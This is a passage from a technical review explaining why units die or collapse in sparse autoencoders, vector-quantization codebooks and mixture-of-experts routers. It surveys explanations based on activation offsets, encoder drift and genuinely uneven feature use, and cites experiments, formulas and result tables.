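3. Over $N$ inputs, the varying part reaches about $C$ standard deviations at most, where $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, $C\approx4.26$. A latent is dead if its constant part is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$, because then no input is likely to lift its score above zero.
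4. Dividing that threshold by the standard deviation from step 1 cancels $\sqrt d$ and leaves

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to be among the $k$ highest scores out of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts differ so much between latents that nearly the same ones lead on every input. The score needed to get in is then roughly fixed at $t=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations of the constant part, which gives

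$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, so $C/\gamma$ is 0.284 and about 39% of latents, $\Phi(-0.284)$, never have a positive score. With $k=64$ and $n=8192$, $t$ is 2.42, so about 98% of latents, $\Phi(2.42-0.284)$, are never in the top $k$. The 98% includes the 39%. At $\gamma=3$, the two figures would be 8% and 84%. They can't exceed 50% and 99.2%, however large the offset, because half of all random directions point toward the mean and $k$ latents are always selected.

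The size of the window matters little here. The share would be 40% with 10,000 inputs and 38% with a million, compared with 39% with 100,000. These latents differ from ones that fire too rarely to appear in a window.

The same offset produces dense latents. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, another 39% of a ReLU dictionary's latents at $\gamma=15$ have constant parts so positive that no input brings their score below zero. Only about 22% respond to what the input contains. In the TopK example, the same reasoning implies that roughly 28 latents are selected on every input, which leaves 36 of the 64 places for about 107 others to share.

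### How well the offset predicts death

On synthetic data with a single large coordinate, a larger offset always led to more dead latents. Simon and colleagues found the same effect whether they changed $\gamma$ through the mean or through the variation, which supports the claim that the effect depends on the ratio.

They then measured $\gamma$ in 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Its rank correlation with the share of latents dead at initialization was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. They fitted no parameter to the death rates. Layers of the same model resemble each other, though, so this is less evidence than 454 independent layers would provide.

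The result also depends on rescaling each token's activations to a common size before measuring $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a large vision model, was −0.61, the opposite of the prediction. The rescaling is reasonable because multiplying a token's activations by a positive number cannot change which scores are positive or which are highest. But $\gamma$ computed from raw activations can be badly misleading.

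Despite the high rank correlation, the predicted percentages are too high in some layers. ESM3 layers with $\gamma$ between about 5 and 15 had 5 to 15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than the formula predicted. The formula assumes that the varying part is normally distributed, but some layers have much more extreme values. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest varying part was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution, which is enough to activate many latents predicted to be dead.

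### Two ways back

A dead latent receives no gradient of its own, so it can recover only if something else changes. Simon and colleagues found that the two kinds of dead latents recover in different ways and at very different speeds.

A latent that TopK doesn't select at first can be selected later as the other latents change. The latents most aligned with the mean learn to reproduce it, and then their activations shrink. This lowers the score needed to enter the top k, so TopK starts selecting other latents. On synthetic data with $\gamma=20$, this took about 200,000 training steps.

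A latent whose score is always negative can't recover just because competing latents shrink. Its score rises only if the learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, which the SAE subtracts from its input, moves toward the mean. With that offset frozen, these latents stayed dead permanently. Even when it was trained, recovery was still incomplete after 2 million steps. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the offset reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At 30 or more, it had covered only 50 to 70% of the distance after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of latents were still dead.

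The offset learns slowly because the gradient on the encoder weights grows with the size of the input, while the gradient on the offset does not. The active latents therefore learn the mean first, which leaves little error to push the offset in a consistent direction. With all weights frozen at $\gamma=20$, the offset reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million. This resembles selection feedback, since the latents that are active at the start remove the error signal that would have brought the others back.

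The first path also kills some active latents, because they fall below zero as the winners shrink and then die by ReLU. At $\gamma=20$ these new deaths canceled about half of the gains from the first path, and at 30 or more they canceled nearly all of them. The total number of dead latents can therefore look constant while many latents are dying and recovering.

How quickly dead latents revive depends on the absolute size of the mean, which $\gamma$ doesn't capture. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and in one comparison both started with about 98% of latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean activation is about 160 times longer than ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

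### Removing the offset

If the mean causes the deaths, subtracting it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues did this by setting $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the center of the activations before training, which adds no computation when the SAE runs. The share of latents dead at initialization fell from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to below 5% on AlphaFold3. After a full training run on ESM3's layer 24, about 75% of latents were dead without centering and almost none with it. The centered dictionaries also captured more known biological concepts.

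This is much stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and left the rest of the SAE alone. Four of the 19 models provide further evidence by accident, because a few tokens with enormous activations distort the mean, so subtracting it moves the data to the wrong place. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 57.6% of latents were dead without centering and 91.7% after subtracting the mean. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, is barely affected by a few extreme tokens, and subtracting it left no latents dead.

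Centering was already common but inconsistent. Anthropic's 2023 dictionaries started with the offset at the mean, but later ones did not. Gao and colleagues centered their activations and said only that it helped training.

The results are less clear for other kinds of SAE. With centering, JumpReLU dictionaries on AlphaFold3 and on Evo1, a genome model, had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active per input when the target was 64. Nearly any latent can stay alive if the dictionary doesn't have to be sparse.

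### Data that vary in only a few directions

Evo1 was the only model whose TopK dictionary still had many dead latents at its middle layer after centering. Centering reduced the share dead at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations account for 99% of the variance, so its effective dimension is only 4. Latents that point along one of those four directions have scores that vary a lot, while most other latents' scores hardly change. A few latents therefore rank in the top K on almost every input, even when all the scores are centered on zero.

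*Whitening* rotates the data onto their principal components and rescales each one to the same variance. It reduced initial deaths to zero in every layer Simon and colleagues tested. When they equalized the variances gradually in Evo1, deaths fell steadily and reached zero about 60% of the way to full whitening. Rescaling each original coordinate separately left 49% of units dead, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

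Saraswatula and Klindt's *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) recommends whitening for a different reason, namely that it stops training from favoring high-variance directions and makes the gradients more stable. Whitening was a standard step in the sparse coding methods of the 1990s. Its drawback is that a direction with a thousandth of the variance of another becomes just as important to reconstruct, even though it may contain mostly noise.

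A milder form of this problem is widespread in language models. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of activations. Effective rank uses the same formula as perplexity of usage, but applies it to the spread of the data along each principal direction instead of to loads. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, it was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs at sites with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

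Their remedy, *Active Subspace Initialization*, changes the dictionary instead of the data. It projects the latents' starting directions onto the principal components with the most variance, so every latent starts where the activations vary. In a dictionary of about a million latents on Llama's attention outputs, the share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%.

At the largest sizes, however, the new initialization alone still left many latents dead. To reach that figure of below 1%, the researchers also had to switch to SparseAdam, an optimizer that leaves a latent's momentum (its running average of past gradients) unchanged while the latent gets no gradient. With the usual Adam optimizer, that average goes stale during long inactivity and can cause a harmful update when the latent next fires. Starting position was therefore only part of the problem, and Wang and colleagues say they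 have not established how low rank causes death.

The initialization doesn't carry over easily to extreme cases such as Evo1. The default setting keeps 768 components, but one or two of them still dominate. Simon and colleagues got low death rates on Evo1 only by keeping one or two components, which puts thousands of latents on a single line or plane.

### Codes in the wrong place

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching*, argued that codebooks collapse because the codes and the encoder's outputs have different distributions. Their experiment with disks of codes and data, which they repeated in their 2026 paper on the same idea, also varied the size of the disks. When the disks had the same center but the codes covered a wider area than the data, utilization fell as low as 45%, while the quantization error (the average squared distance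 from a data point to its code) rose only from 0.05 to 0.08. When the codes covered too small an area, 93% of them were in use but the error was 0.36. Perplexity also fell from 345 to 63, probably because codes near the edge had to represent all the data beyond them.

The 2026 paper gives a theorem that connects the two failures. It assumes that the codes are drawn at random from one distribution and the data from another, which fills a bounded region. Every code gets used given enough data, and the error vanishes given enough codes, if and only if the two distributions cover the same region. Codes outside the data's region can go unused, while the error stays large for any data that the codes' region doesn't cover. The theorem concerns only whether each code is used at all, so it doesn't guarantee that codes are used evenly.

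To test how much the start matters, they gave several training methods the same fixed data, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The codes started as random draws around zero. All the methods did well when the data were also centered on zero. When the mean was 5 in every coordinate, which is an offset ratio of 5, the existing methods did poorly. Their own method did not. It adds a loss that measures the distance between the two distributions, treating both as normal:

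$$L_W=\sqrt{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the mean and covariance of the encoder outputs, and $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ are those of the codes. This is the Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions. The first term measures how far apart the centers are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. In one dimension, the second term is the squared difference between the standard deviations. The loss moves only the codes, so the encoder can still learn any distribution.

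On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the effect was dramatic:

| Codes | Method | Utilization | Perplexity of usage | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Standard | 2.5% | 361 | 0.0294 |
| 16,384 | With matching | 100% | 15,539 | 0.0242 |
| 100,000 | Standard | 0.4% | 337 | 0.0295 |
| 100,000 | With matching | 100% | 93,265 | 0.0223 |

The standard method used about 400 codes in both cases, so making the codebook six times larger had no benefit. With matching, the larger codebook reduced the loss by about 8%.

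These results don't show that position alone caused the collapse. The matching loss depends on the mean and covariance of all the codes, so it gives unused codes a gradient too. This both breaks selection feedback and corrects the mismatch, and either could explain the loss's success. The normal approximation also limits the method. If the data form two separate clusters, a single broad cloud of codes can have the same mean and covariance but leave many codes in the gap. In a synthetic test of this kind, matching by mean and covariance got worse as the clusters moved apart, and a slower method that compares all pairs of points did better.

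A comparison by Fang, Mou and colleagues gives better evidence that the relation between codes and data matters even when the data don't change. They froze the encoder of a finished image model and trained new codebooks of 65,536 codes on its outputs. Standard training used only 0.2% of the codes, so changes in the encoder can't have caused the collapse. With a matching loss, utilization was 99.6%, and the quantization error fell from 0.422 to 0.201. But updating the codes with running averages raised utilization to 65.5% without a matching loss, so the learning rule matters as well.

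The same paper proves that a codebook with the smallest possible quantization error uses every code, unless fewer codes could already represent the data perfectly. An unused code could be reassigned to part of another code's region. Each of the two codes would then represent a smaller, more uniform set of points, and the error would fall, so the original codebook can't have had the smallest possible error.

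Unused codes show that a codebook could be better, but a codebook that uses every code can still be poor. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are two codes. If they divide the interval at 0.15, both are in use, but the error is about 0.051 even when each code sits in the middle of its part. Dividing it at 0.5 gives 0.021. The proof also concerns only the best possible codebook, and ordinary training may produce a much worse one.

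### A shared direction in the router

For expert layers, the geometric argument concerns what a router learns more than where it starts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, begin from the fact that a router is usually a linear map. If $P$ is the matrix of router weights and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two token vectors, then

$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert\le\lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert\Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert+\lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

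where $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions in which the tokens vary. The last term is small when those directions contain most of the variation. Tokens that are close together along them must then get similar logits. The researchers compared pairs of tokens from 16 text sequences in the middle layers of five pretrained models, and similar tokens did get similar logits in all five.

The inequality holds for any linear router, so the test mainly shows that the bound is tight enough to be useful. The inequality also works in only one direction. Tokens that were far apart sometimes had similar logits, which contradicts the paper's statement that similarity between tokens is "necessary" as well as sufficient for similar expert use. Tokens with similar logits can also go to different experts if two experts are nearly tied.

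The connection with collapse is clear if each token is written as $h_i=\mu+\xi_i$, a shared part plus its own variation, as was done for SAEs. The logits are then $P\mu+P\xi_i$, and $P\mu$ favors the same experts on every token. For example, with three experts and $P\mu=(4,1,1)$, the first expert has the largest logit on every token if the entries of $P\xi_i$ always lie between $-1$ and $1$.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that a balancing loss pushes the router to make all the entries of $P\mu$ equal. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the softmax nor the ranking, so routing then depends only on $P\xi_i$. The balancing loss thus removes the shared part's effect on routing, as mean-centering would. The proof assumes small logits and a router that trains on the balancing loss alone, so a real router should only partly suppress the shared direction.

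The models they examined are consistent with this. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, tokens become more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 their router logits do not, and the router responds less to the direction the tokens share. The researchers found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without a balancing loss. But its tokens don't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. The model was also trained with a different optimizer.

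They also strengthened the shared direction by repeating each input up to 12 times, and unrelated texts were then routed to increasingly similar sets of experts. Even without repetition, gpt-oss-20b routed a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon to nearly the same experts in its late layers while it read the prompt. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but by much more when the text included the model's answers. An expert can therefore look dispensable if the sample contains only prompts.

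None of this shows that a shared direction *starts* the collapse of a router. Shazeer and colleagues set the starting weights to zero, which makes $P\mu$ zero, so no expert starts out of reach of the data. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick saw no fully collapsed routers among released models, but developers would be unlikely to release one.

The gradients that Ahrac and colleagues derived suggest how a shared direction could worsen selection feedback. An update along the current token $x$ changes the expert's score on another token $x'$ in proportion to $x\cdot x'$. That product averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, while $x\cdot x$ averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. If $\gamma$ is 3, an update changes other tokens' scores by about 90% as much, on average, as the current token's score. An expert that does well on one kind of token could therefore gain an advantage on almost all tokens.

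### What the start does not explain

The offset formula for ReLU dictionaries doesn't contain the number of latents. Anthropic's three 2024 dictionaries were ReLU SAEs on the same layer of the same model, so an offset would have caused the same share of latents to start dead in each. But after training, the share of dead latents was much higher in the larger dictionaries, and in the largest it exceeded the formula's maximum of 50%. Something other than the offset must have killed many of those latents or prevented them from recovering.

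Latents can also die during training. Simon and colleagues trained centered ReLU dictionaries on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, and no latents were dead at initialization. With the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, about 80% were dead by the end.

Even a codebook that perfectly matched the encoder's outputs at the start would not stay matched, because those outputs change during training. Fang, Guo and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to solve the problem through initialization, and they apply their matching loss throughout training.

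## The view that units are left behind by moving inputs

As a VQ model's encoder learns, its outputs can move away from a code faster than the code can follow. The code can then die even if it started in the right place. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) argue that this movement, or *drift*, is the fundamental cause of codebook collapse.

### From one encoder update to a dead code

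Their argument starts with a codebook that already fits, which rules out a bad start as the explanation. K-means has placed each code at the mean of the encoder outputs in its *cell*, the region closer to that code than to any other. Lu and colleagues prove that VQ training with a frozen encoder and a suitably shrinking learning rate converges to a solution of this kind, so the codebook has no reason to change until the encoder does. They then let the encoder learn from one input at a time:

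1. The first input, $x_1$, selects code $c_1$. The codebook loss moves $c_1$ toward the encoder's output for $x_1$, and all the other codes stay where they are.
2. The same training step changes the encoder's parameters by $\Delta\theta$. All inputs share these parameters, so the output for another input, $x_2$, moves too. It moves by about $J(x_2)\,\Delta\theta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters.
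3. The code $c_2$, which used to represent $x_2$, has not moved. If the output for $x_2$ has crossed the border of that code's cell, $x_2$ now selects a different code.
4. $c_2$ therefore misses the update that would have moved it toward the new output, and later encoder updates can leave it further behind.

The fourth step doesn't always lead to a dead code. A code dies only if every input leaves its cell and no other input enters. Whether this happens depends on how far the outputs move in one update compared with the size of the cells.

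Suppose four groups of outputs lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a code on each. If an update moves all the outputs by 0.4, each group is still closest to its own code, and the codes can catch up. If it moves them by 2, the groups lie at 2, 3, 4 and 5. The code at 2 now gets one group, the code at 3 gets the other three, and the codes at 0 and 1 get none. The code at 3 then moves toward 4, and the codes at 0 and 1 stay dead unless the outputs move back.

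Unlike Kiselev's feedback model and the offset formula for SAEs, drift gives a reason why larger codebooks should collapse more. If the codes in the example were only 0.5 apart, a move of 0.4 would carry the groups into neighboring cells. Each code in a large codebook also gets fewer chances to learn. If $K$ codes are equally likely to be selected, a batch of $n$ vectors selects a given code at least once with probability $1-(1-1/K)^n$. For 4,096 vectors, this probability is 98% with 1,024 codes but only 22% with 16,384.

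Lu and colleagues illustrate drift with 16 codes that lag behind a cloud of 1,500 points as it moves from the origin toward the point (10, 10). But the cloud moves by one standard deviation in each coordinate in the first batch alone, so the demonstration doesn't show that real encoders move fast enough to cause the problem.

### Earlier evidence from real encoders

The idea predates Lu and colleagues by several years. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*, suggested that encoder outputs might change too quickly for a codebook in which only the selected codes learn. They kept a sample of recent outputs and, early in training, periodically refitted the whole codebook to it with k-means. They also tried training the codes at 10 times the normal learning rate.

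On a speech recognition task, the standard method had a usage perplexity of only 16. Rescaling the encoder's outputs barely changed this (16.5). Adding the faster learning rate to the rescaling raised it to 151, adding the refits instead raised it to 393, and adding both raised it to 574. With all three changes, the error rate in recognizing speech sounds fell from 16.9% to 9.8%. The refits would correct poor initialization as well as drift, and Łańcucki and colleagues blamed both. The gain from the faster learning rate is better evidence for drift, because that change affects neither the starting positions nor the rule that only selected codes learn.

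In *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023) put a codebook of 1,024 codes inside an image classifier and initialized it with k-means, so that every code was in use. After one training step, fewer than half were still in use, and within 16 steps the share was approaching 1%.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the starting position mattered far more than drift or anything else that happened later. The paper lists 81.4% of codes as active with a k-means start and 6.8% with a random start, but doesn't explain why the first figure is so much higher than in the early collapse.

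Huh and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate gradually from a low value led to more even use of the codes, and that one of their models, a vision transformer, collapsed without this warm-up. A low rate slows both the codes and the encoder. It probably helps because each step is too small to move many encoder outputs out of their cells.

Their main remedy gave all the codes a shared, learned offset and scale:

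$$c_i=m+s\odot\tilde c_i$$

Here $\tilde c_i$ is the code's own vector, and $m$ and $s$ shift and stretch the entire codebook, coordinate by coordinate. Training any selected code also updates $m$ and $s$, so the unselected codes move too. Perplexity rose from 11 to 648 in one classifier, from 32 to 300 in a second and from 113 to 299 in the vision transformer, and accuracy rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. All the models were initialized with k-means, and the correction can't move one dead code on its own, so the gains suggest that the codebook as a whole had ended up in the wrong place or at the wrong scale during training.

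### The batch-size prediction

If codes die because they miss updates, larger batches should help, since more codes get an update each time the encoder changes. Lu and colleagues claim that a batch containing the whole dataset would eliminate dead codes. They tested the prediction by training a standard VQ-VAE with 64 codes at different batch sizes on CelebA-HQ, 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Larger batches consistently gave a lower reconstruction FID (rFID), which measures how much a set of reconstructed images differs statistically from the originals.

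This is weak evidence, because the test reports image quality, not how many codes were in use. Larger batches also make gradients less noisy, which could improve the images without affecting dead codes. The encoder turns each image into 4,096 vectors, an average of 64 per code, so even a small batch could update nearly every code if the codes were used fairly evenly.

The collapse that Huh and colleagues observed is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that codes fall out of use because they miss updates. Their batches contained up to about a million vectors, and all 1,024 codes were in use at the start, so the first step probably updated nearly all of them. More than half still fell out of use. Those codes seem to have received updates that were too small, which supports the general idea of drift but not the stronger claim.

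### Moving the codes that were not selected

Lu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, NS-VQ (non-stationary VQ), aims to move each unselected code by as much as the outputs in its cell have just moved. Measuring that movement would require rerunning the encoder on inputs outside the batch, so they estimate it by assuming that nearby outputs move together. A code near the current output should then move almost as much as that output, and a distant code should hardly move.

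In the version they tested, however, they replaced the movement of the output with the gap between the output and the code, because this worked better. An unselected code $c_j$ then moves in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_e(x)-c_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\big(z_e(x)-c_j\big)$$

The value of $2\sigma^2$ started at 1 and fell by 10% after every pass through the data. At the start, the exponential weight is 0.37 for a code at distance 1 and 0.02 for one at distance 2, so the rule does little for codes that are already far behind.

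The final rule no longer estimates drift. It pulls losing codes toward the current input, much as leaky learning did in Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments. Selection feedback would explain its success just as well as drift would.

The second remedy, TransVQ, passes the whole codebook through a small transformer network and trains only the network, leaving the original codes fixed. When an input selects one transformed code, the update to the network changes all the others too. This extends the approach of Huh and colleagues, since the network can change the codes much more flexibly than a shared offset and scale can. The codes are not forced to move in the same way as the encoder's outputs, but nearly all of them stayed in use.

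The CelebA-HQ figures below are for 8,912 codes with 64 dimensions each. The ImageNet models had a different architecture and trained for only four epochs, and their results don't include utilization.

| Method | Utilization, CelebA-HQ | rFID, CelebA-HQ | rFID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC | below 1% | 26.00 | 0.600 |
| VQGAN-EMA | 100% | 19.39 | 1.270 |
| NS-VQ | 100% | 14.01 | 0.561 |
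| TransVQ | 100% | 13.70 | 0.432 |

VQGAN-FC normally uses codes with few dimensions, so 64 dimensions put it at a disadvantage. With three-dimensional codes on CelebA-HQ, it used 34% of the codebook and had an rFID of 17.57, close to NS-VQ's 16.89 and TransVQ's 17.35. SimVQ, an earlier method that applies a single linear map to the codebook, also used the whole codebook and slightly beat NS-VQ on ImageNet, with an rFID of 0.551.

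VQGAN-EMA is the most informative comparison for the cause of collapse. It updates codes with running averages, and Łańcucki and colleagues showed that this mostly amounts to changing the codes' learning rate. Every code was in use, even though unselected codes still get no update. This again suggests that codes can stay in use despite drift if their learning rate is high enough. But in ImageNet tests by Fang, Guo and colleagues, running averages left 85.5% of 16,384 codes unused.

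### Empty cells without drift

If drift were the root cause, codes should stay in use when the data don't move. Ordinary k-means tests this directly, because it runs on a fixed dataset and processes all of it at every step. Bradley, Bennett and Demiriz (2000), in *Constrained K-Means Clustering*, often found clusters with few or no points when they used more than about 10 dimensions and 20 clusters. They proposed requiring a minimum number of points in each cluster to prevent this.

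A cell can become empty on fixed data because neighboring centers move. For example, with points at 0, 1, 11 and 12 and centers at −5, 6 and 17, the left center gets the point at 0, the right center gets the point at 12, and the middle center gets the other two. Each center then moves to the mean of its points, which puts the centers at 0, 6 and 12. The point at 1 is now closest to the left center and the point at 11 is closest to the right one, so the middle center has no points and stays dead.

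Empty clusters show that codes can die without drift, even with every data point in the batch. They don't refute Lu and colleagues' claim that drift can kill codes in a codebook that already fits, because those codes start at a k-means solution and the three centers in this example did not.

Neural codebooks also collapse on fixed data. Fang, Mou and colleagues found this with a frozen encoder, and Fang, Guo and colleagues found it with normally distributed data and poorly initialized codes. Fang, Guo and colleagues used 50,000 vectors per step for 16,384 codes, so their batches were not small. SAEs, which usually train on activations from a frozen model, have dead latents too.

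A bad start can also persist for reasons unrelated to empty cells. *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, on noisy, high-dimensional data, the standard algorithm very probably returns the grouping it started with. Each point's own noise is included in its cluster's mean, which makes that mean closer to the point than the other clusters' means are. Hartigan's algorithm, another version of k-means, avoids this problem.

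Drift is therefore not the root cause of codebook collapse in general, but the rapid collapse that Huh and colleagues observed is good evidence that drift can be the cause in a particular network.

### Tokens that move toward their experts

In an MoE layer, the tokens' vectors also change as earlier layers learn, but part of this movement depends on the router itself. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, analyzed a layer that runs one expert, $k$, per token and returns $y=x+g_k(x)E_k(x)$. The gradient reaches the token vector $x$ partly through the expert and partly through the gate. With a softmax over all experts, the gate's part is

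$$\sum_j \alpha_j w_j,\qquad \alpha_j=g_k\,(\delta_{kj}-g_j)\;E_k(x)\cdot\nabla_y L$$

where $w_j$ is the router's row for expert $j$, and $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The same numbers $\alpha_j$ multiply $x$ in the updates to the router's rows that Ahrac and colleagues derived. The router's rows therefore move along the token while earlier layers learn to move the token along the rows.

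Suppose a layer has two experts with gates of 0.8 and 0.2. It runs the first, whose output reduces the loss, with $E_1(x)\cdot\nabla_y L=-1$. Then $\alpha_1=-0.16$ and $\alpha_2=0.16$. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the token toward $w_1$ and away from $w_2$. If the expert's output increased the loss, both directions would reverse. The token is therefore pulled toward the selected expert only when that expert's output reduces the loss, although Chi and colleagues describe the pull as a general tendency.

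A useful expert draws its tokens closer, unlike a codebook that falls behind its inputs. The commitment loss has a similar effect in VQ models, and Huh and colleagues found that after a collapse the encoder learns to produce outputs near the few remaining codes. Tokens may move away from an unselected expert's row, but the push is proportional to the expert's gate value, so it is weak when that value is already small.

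Chi and colleagues were mainly concerned with the tokens' representations. They argued that routing tends to squeeze the token vectors into a smaller space, because the gate's rows for $N$ experts span at most $N$ dimensions, usually far fewer than the vectors have. Their model had 32 experts and 768-dimensional token vectors. But the argument covers only the gate's part of the gradient. The part that passes through the expert isn't confined to those dimensions, and pushing the vectors along 32 directions doesn't by itself remove variation along the others.

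"On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts" used a language model trained on text in 94 languages to measure how much the vectors sent to the same expert varied, relative to the differences between experts. This ratio fell steadily during training with a standard router, though not close to zero. It rose with the paper's alternative router, X-MoE, which compares tokens and experts in only 16 dimensions and ignores the lengths of their vectors. X-MoE also improved the average score on seven language tasks from 63.8 to 65.3. A falling ratio is ambiguous, since it could mean either that the vectors are collapsing or that the experts have divided the tokens more cleanly.

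After the first 15,000 of 125,000 steps, tokens also changed experts between checkpoints much more often with the standard router than with X-MoE. Both models had a balancing loss, and the measurements don't cover whether any expert fell out of use. They are evidence that inputs move between experts during training, but not that this movement causes experts to fall out of use.

Do, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, restate the gradient argument more than they independently confirm it, and use it to motivate routing with a codebook. They use "representation collapse" to mean that experts become alike, whereas Chi and colleagues applied the term to the token vectors. They also prove that some tokens end up assigned to the wrong expert if the router's rows settle long before the attention layer that produces the tokens. That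 would be the MoE version of units left behind by moving inputs. They justify assuming that the router settles first on the grounds that it is much simpler than an attention layer, but a simple router can still keep adjusting for as long as its inputs change.

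## The view that uneven use is often correct

On a fourth view, much of what researchers call collapse accurately reflects the data, or the model they are studying. The patterns that units represent are not equally common. The word "the" appears in almost every English paragraph and the melting point of tungsten in very few, so a unit for the first should be active much more often than a unit for the second. The explanations based on selection feedback, bad starting positions and drift instead treat collapse as a failure and assume that a healthy model would use its units about equally.

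### Dense latents that keep coming back

A latent that fires on a third of all tokens may not be a defect, even though an SAE should describe each token with a few specific concepts. Some density follows from the dictionary's settings. In one dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, TopK kept 512 of only 2,048 latents, so the average latent was active on 25% of tokens whatever it represented. Density is harder to explain when a dictionary has thousands of rare latents and a few dense ones. Gao and colleagues listed four dense latents that recur in dictionaries for GPT-2 small, active on about 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens. Accidents of training would be unlikely to produce the same latents repeatedly.

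Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents.

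The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, far fewer than the original or the control. This happened with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In all these SAEs, the number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared. Their absence shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but that could be a constant offset. A large offset also produces latents that are always on, and Sun and colleagues found a group of very frequent latents that line up with the offset their SAEs had learned. Removing the subspace would remove such an offset along with any meaningful signal, so the researchers had to look at what dense latents do to show that they carry information.

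### What the dense latents track

For this they used Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, in the version with about 16,000 latents per layer. They sorted the dense latents into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
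| Context-binding | Whichever topic the text is currently about | Over 75% of steering changes go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted (or most suppressed) tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "of" | AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
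| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, and the meaningful-word latents also appear early. Alphabet latents become dense only in the last layer, where 21 of them make up 20% of the dense latents. It makes sense for a model to keep some of these signals in every activation vector. Predicting a period, for example, requires knowing how long the sentence already is.

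The nullspace latents have the best-tested function. A language model ends by multiplying its final vector by an output matrix to score each possible next token. Some directions barely affect those scores, even though the vector is often large along them. In the last layer, only 0.4% of latents passed the nullspace test, but 75% of those were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

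A weak direction can still matter because the model rescales the final vector to a standard size before this multiplication. A large value along a weak direction therefore shrinks the rest of the vector. If that reduces the difference between two tokens' scores from 4 to 2, the first token goes from about 55 times as likely as the second to about 7 times, and the prediction becomes less certain.

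Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 tokens of web text. They removed the information along one latent's direction at a time and measured the entropy of the predictions, using 50 random latents for comparison. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones, and one had an especially large effect. Removing its direction lowered the entropy, and the change was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed. This is good evidence that Gemma uses that direction to control its confidence. The finding doesn't extend to all nullspace latents, since others had hardly any effect.

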